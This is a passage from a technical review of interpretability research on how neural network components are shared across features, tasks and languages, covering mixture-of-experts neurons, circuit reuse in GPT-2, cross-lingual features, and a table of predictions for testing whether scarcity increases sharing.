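*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) supports this in toy models. Networks with experts gave more features their own dimensions than dense networks did, at a comparable loss. The networks with experts did not show the sharp boundary that Elhage and colleagues found between storing and sharing features. Experts specialized in coherent groups of features if their starting weights encouraged it.

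*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests real language models, including dense and mixture-of-experts versions of OLMo. The researchers tried to detect concepts from the activations of one neuron, then from several. A single expert neuron often did almost as well as a group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. This shows that many concepts have a neuron that detects them well, but that neuron may have other functions too, because the test covers only a chosen set of concepts. A model with more neurons also offers more candidates, so its best neuron for a concept may be good even if its typical neuron is no less polysemantic. Experts can therefore be less polysemantic than dense layers and still be far from having one function per neuron.

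### The same parts in different tasks and languages

A component that contributes to two tasks may do the same job in both. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the other, the text lists objects such as a blue pencil and a black necklace, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

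Both circuits start with attention heads that detect a repeated word, and both end with heads that copy a word from earlier in the text. In between, the names task uses heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while the colours task uses other heads that steer them towards the right object. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

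GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The heads that suppress the repeated name were active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as the explanation of the names task predicted. This is module reuse, because knowing what the heads do in one task helped explain and even correct the model's errors in the other.

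Models don't always reuse circuits. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares almost nothing with the names circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews later work, including a study in which the names circuit needed extra connections when the wording changed. It concludes that researchers should not assume that a circuit will, or won't, be reused in a new setting.

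Larger models may also reuse more features across languages. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Its researchers compared the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Sharing was highest in the middle layers, and the larger model's advantage was greatest for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

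The shared features also do the same job in each language. When asked for the opposite of "small" in any of the three languages, the model used common features for smallness and for opposites. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each language. But they had to make the new features about six times as strong as normal, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

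A feature for addition in the same model is an even clearer example. It is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. This happens both in simple sums and when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature does the same addition in sums, citations and astronomical tables, but someone who saw only the texts might call it polysemantic because they are so different.

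It is less certain that size causes more reuse. Anthropic compared only two models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features for toxic language overlapped somewhat more between languages in an 8-billion-parameter model than in one with 1.7 billion. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects became more alike across languages with size in some model families and barely changed in others.

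How much a model shares across languages also depends on the languages and the training data. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that grammatical mechanisms transfer better between similar languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data grew from 20% to 90%.

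Some of this overlap is genuine reuse. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes a feature that was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the tested languages that have grammatical gender. Other overlap is trivial. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages in the model BLOOM detected punctuation or brackets. An overlap score can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to check what the features do.

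A large model could reuse its mechanisms widely and still pack many unrelated ones into the same neurons, so the evidence on tasks and languages neither supports nor refutes the prediction that scarcity increases component sharing.

### Predictions and how to refute them

Researchers could test each of these predictions by disabling components one at a time and counting how many unrelated functions get worse, ignoring effects below a fixed cutoff.

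| Change | Predicted effect on component sharing | Evidence so far | What would refute the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider model, same data | Rises until every feature has a direction, then falls | Toy models of Guo and colleagues; no counts in language models | Sharing keeps rising after the model has stopped learning new functions |
| Wider model, richer data | Changes little, while each pair of features interferes less | Final matrices of four model families; weaker interference in Huang and colleagues' larger models | Functions per neuron fall steadily with size, or interference between pairs does not fall |
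| Longer training at a fixed size | Rises until the slack is gone, then levels off | Larger circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models; fewer features after generalization in Bereska and colleagues' network | Over several runs, later versions do more but have fewer functions per neuron |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Rises for the functions that the student keeps | Heavier reliance on fewer components in *Distilled Circuits*; no counts of functions | Students keep the teacher's functions, have no spare copies to lose, and share no more than the teacher |
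| Pruning, followed by more training | Falls, because connections become scarce and neurons do not | Smaller circuits after sparse training; pruning alone tests only whether features survive | Functions per neuron rise as training removes connections |
| Rounding weights after training | Changes little, while weak features blur | Feature survival in Duan's two models; no counts of functions | Disabling a neuron harms clearly more functions after rounding than before |
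| Mixture of experts instead of a dense model | Falls, because there are more neurons and few are active at once | Toy models; single-neuron tests in *The Expert Strikes Back* | At equal loss, expert neurons have as many functions as dense ones |
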